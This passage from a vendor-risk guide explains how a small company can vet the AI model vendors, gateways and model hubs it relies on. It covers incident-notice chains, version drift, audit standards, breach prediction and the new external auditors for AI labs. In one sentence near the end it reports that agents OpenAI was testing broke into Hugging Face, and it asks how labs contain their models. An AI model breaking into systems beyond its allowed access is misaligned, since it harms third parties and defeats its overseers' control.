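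All three vendors supply lists of subprocessors, but none of the lists includes the tools the vendor uses to handle support requests. Some ChatGPT users appeared in the Mixpanel data because they had sent help requests. The furniture company's employees sometimes paste a customer's complaint into a support request when they report a fault, so the company tells them to use invented examples instead.

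The gateway's access needs the closest check because it holds the keys for both developers' models. The engineer asks whether the gateway company ran LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious version from October 2026, and how it checked. The company replies that it had pinned an older version, searched its build logs that afternoon and found no copies of 1.107.0. It sends the search results, which are much better evidence than a general statement about scanning.

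OakLab signs its weights, and the cloud host checks the signature each time a server starts. This makes it harder for the host's employees to replace the model without OakLab's knowledge. But OakLab tested the model without the gateway's added instructions or backup model. The furniture company therefore runs its acceptance test through all three companies' systems, then repeats it with the backup.

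Each contract allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. If a breach starts at the cloud host, which tells OakLab, which tells the gateway company, which tells the furniture company, the news could take

3 × 72 = 216 hours,

or nine days. The furniture company asks OakLab to notify it directly, which removes one step.

The servers are in Germany, but OakLab and the gateway company are American. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require a US provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. That may be acceptable for emails about garden benches, but the company should mention it in its own privacy assessment.

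A small customer won't get the right to send its own auditors into a large cloud host. The furniture company can realistically ask for each vendor's latest audit report, a summary of its last security test, and answers to questions about any failures in either. A company that spends a few hundred dollars a month may not be able to change any contract terms, but it can still reject a vendor or send less data. For example, if a program replaces names and street addresses with placeholders before an email leaves the company, a breach at any of the three vendors will reveal less.

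To prepare for an exit, the company keeps its own copies of its instructions, test emails and any examples it used to customise the model. Once a year it runs entirely on the backup for an afternoon. It also keeps a way to reach OakLab without the gateway, in case it has to drop the gateway as suddenly as OpenAI dropped Mixpanel. Leaving can't recover data an attacker has already copied, so the retention period matters more than the deletion clause.

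### When the hosted model changes

When a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, even an improvement can break software that uses it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The later version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which a person could ignore but which would cause an error in a program that ran the answers directly.

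Many vendors therefore offer dated versions. A general name such as `reply-latest` refers to the newest model, while `reply-2026-06-01` should keep referring to the same one. These work like a branch name and a commit hash on Hugging Face, except that the customer can't check that the dated name still refers to the same model and has to trust the vendor.

Even if the vendor keeps the promise, the replies can change, because they also depend on the serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that lowered the quality of some Claude replies in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests to servers configured for a different kind of request. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Specifying a dated version did not protect customers from this.

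The vendor may also change its filters or standing instructions, or start serving a reduced-precision copy of the model. The furniture company should ask the vendor which of these changes count as a new version. The company's own gateway can also switch to the backup model without notice. The company should record the model name returned with each reply and set an alert for unexpected names.

The monthly acceptance test would catch a lasting change only after 15 days on average, if changes come at random times. A small daily check is faster. Suppose a program sends 20 old emails a day, chosen at random from a large collection, and checks the replies for errors it can recognise. Normally 1% of replies fail, but after a bad change 10% do. If the program raises an alarm at two or more failures, the chance of an alarm on any day after the change is

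1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 61%.

On a normal day it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%.

The company would usually learn of the change within two days and would get about one false alarm every two months. The check can't detect errors the program doesn't recognise, so an employee still needs to read the monthly results.

Dated versions also expire. A company can keep an old software package on its own server for years, but it loses access to a hosted model on the day the vendor retires it. The furniture company needs enough notice to test the replacement, adjust its instructions and test again with new emails. Thirty days would probably be enough for an email assistant, but a hospital or bank might need several months.

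### The model hub as a vendor

A company that downloads its models also has a vendor, even if it pays nothing. Hugging Face decides which files to scan, what the labels mean, who may take over an abandoned name and which models to remove. Its ownership may soon change. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion and wrote that more than 200,000 companies use the hub.

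Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's hardware. The deal was still pending in December 2026, and Nvidia expected to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia would own the hub and compete with many of the companies that publish models there. It has released more than 500 models on the hub, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (Axios, 2026) raises the possibility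 that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products.

None of this makes the hub's files less safe today, and a richer owner could pay for better scanning. But Huang made his promises in a blog post, so a company that relies on the hub should check whether the terms of service include them. It should also check whether Nvidia will be able to see which models each customer downloads, because that record could reveal a lot about a company's plans, particularly to an owner that also sells it hardware.

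A buyer should also check how consistently a hub applies its own rules. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access. In October 2026 it removed a model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. In November Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions were still available, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference. The rule is hard to apply because removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the model is meant for attacks. A model's presence on the hub therefore doesn't mean that anyone there has approved it.

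The company's internal mirror already provides most of an exit plan. If the hub changed its terms or started charging, the engineer would only have to find another source for updates.

### Questionnaires, certificates and regulations

A small company can base parts of its review on questions, standards and contract terms that several organisations have published.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released its AI Controls Matrix in 2025, with 243 controls in 18 areas. Vendors describe their own practices in AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on the matrix. The questionnaire comes closest to covering the full list, but at the basic level nobody outside the vendor checks the answers.

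For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a vendor's controls for security and, if the vendor chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, so it is much more useful. The buyer should check which product the report covers, which tests failed, and which suppliers the vendor has left out. The carve-out method allows a report to exclude the controls that a supplier operates.

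ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. A certificate means an auditor found a working management system. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a model, so a certified vendor can still sell a model that leaks addresses.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) has 13 principles, which the standards body ETSI used as the basis for a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should help customers deal with model changes, for instance through early access and versioned interfaces. The code is voluntary and has no certificate, so a vendor that says it follows the code is vouching for itself.

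DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must include terms on data locations, help during incidents and the right to end the contract. For important services, the contracts must also include inspection rights and an exit plan. The furniture company isn't bound by DORA but could use the same terms in its own contracts.

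| Instrument | What it gives a buyer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | The vendor's own answers on a wide range of AI and security controls | Outside checking, at the basic level |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm's tests of security controls over a period | Model behaviour; suppliers that the vendor excludes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An auditor's confirmation that the vendor manages AI systematically | Any pass mark for a particular model |
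| UK code and ETSI standard | Security requirements for the whole life of an AI system, including changes | Proof that the vendor meets them |
| DORA | Contract terms on incidents, location, inspection and exit | Requirements specific to models, such as tests or notice of new weights |

These instruments would have helped only a little with Mixpanel. A SOC 2 report covers whether a vendor has a process for managing risks from suppliers, but it doesn't certify each supplier. DORA's strictest terms apply to services that support important functions, and a website analytics tool would seldom qualify. Most reviewers would have considered both Mixpanel and the data the attacker took from it unimportant.

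### Whether questionnaires predict breaches

Completed vendor questionnaires are usually confidential, so researchers have had little chance to compare them with later breaches. The nearest evidence comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which compared organisations' answers to cyber insurance questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that said they hardened their systems, for instance by turning off functions they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident. Multi-factor login, which nearly every questionnaire asks about, had a much weaker link to avoiding incidents.

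Answers can therefore be informative, though some questions are far more useful than others. The result may not carry over fully to vendors, because a vendor that exaggerates to a small customer risks much less than an organisation that misleads its insurer and could lose its cover. Marsh also sells cyber insurance and advice. Careful organisations probably also differ from careless ones in ways that no questionnaire records.

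A buyer can also assess a vendor from the outside, without its cooperation. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) trained a program to predict breaches from 258 external measurements of things like badly configured servers and spam from an organisation's network. It flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those that did not.

Suppose a buyer applied such a tool to 1,000 vendors, of which 50 would have a breach in the next year. It would flag

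50 × 0.9 = 45 vendors that would have a breach

950 × 0.1 = 95 vendors that would not.

About a third of the flagged vendors would have a breach, compared with 5% of all vendors. A flag is therefore useful for deciding which vendors to examine more closely, but it isn't enough reason to cancel a contract. An attack like the one on Mixpanel would also be hard to predict with the tool, because nobody can measure from outside whether an employee will respond to a convincing text message.

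A questionnaire is more useful for learning facts and setting obligations than for predicting breaches. The furniture company learned from its review that the gateway stored emails for 90 days, and changed the setting. That reduced the harm a future breach could do, without anyone having to predict one. A long questionnaire that nobody acts on doesn't help this way, and it takes time the engineer could spend limiting what the vendor receives.

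### What the new external auditors may add

Customers can't inspect a large AI lab's internals, but an auditor might be able to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

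In December they agreed that by the end of 2026 each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also announce a plan for technical controls, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

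The planned controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so buyers have reason to ask any lab how it contains its own models. A good answer would describe how the lab isolates its tests, who watches them and who can stop them. Customers cannot check that answer themselves, but an auditor with access to the lab's records could.

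The commitment has large gaps, however. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments also don't name a common standard for the audits or promise that customers will see the results. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. This is also normal for SOC 2 reports, but SOC 2 audits use published criteria, so a reader knows what the accounting firm was looking for.

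The audits may also miss what a particular buyer needs to know. "Model safety" doesn't obviously include a website's analytics supplier, so an audit might have missed Mixpanel. The six signatories don't include Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest cloud hosts, or the many smaller companies that run gateways. OakLab, as a small developer, would have made no such commitment.

From January, a customer of one of the six can ask who the auditor is, which models and systems the audit covers, what standard it uses and whether customers can read the findings. A report that lists failures and when they were fixed is better evidence than any questionnaire, but a customer learns very little about the model from the auditor's name alone.
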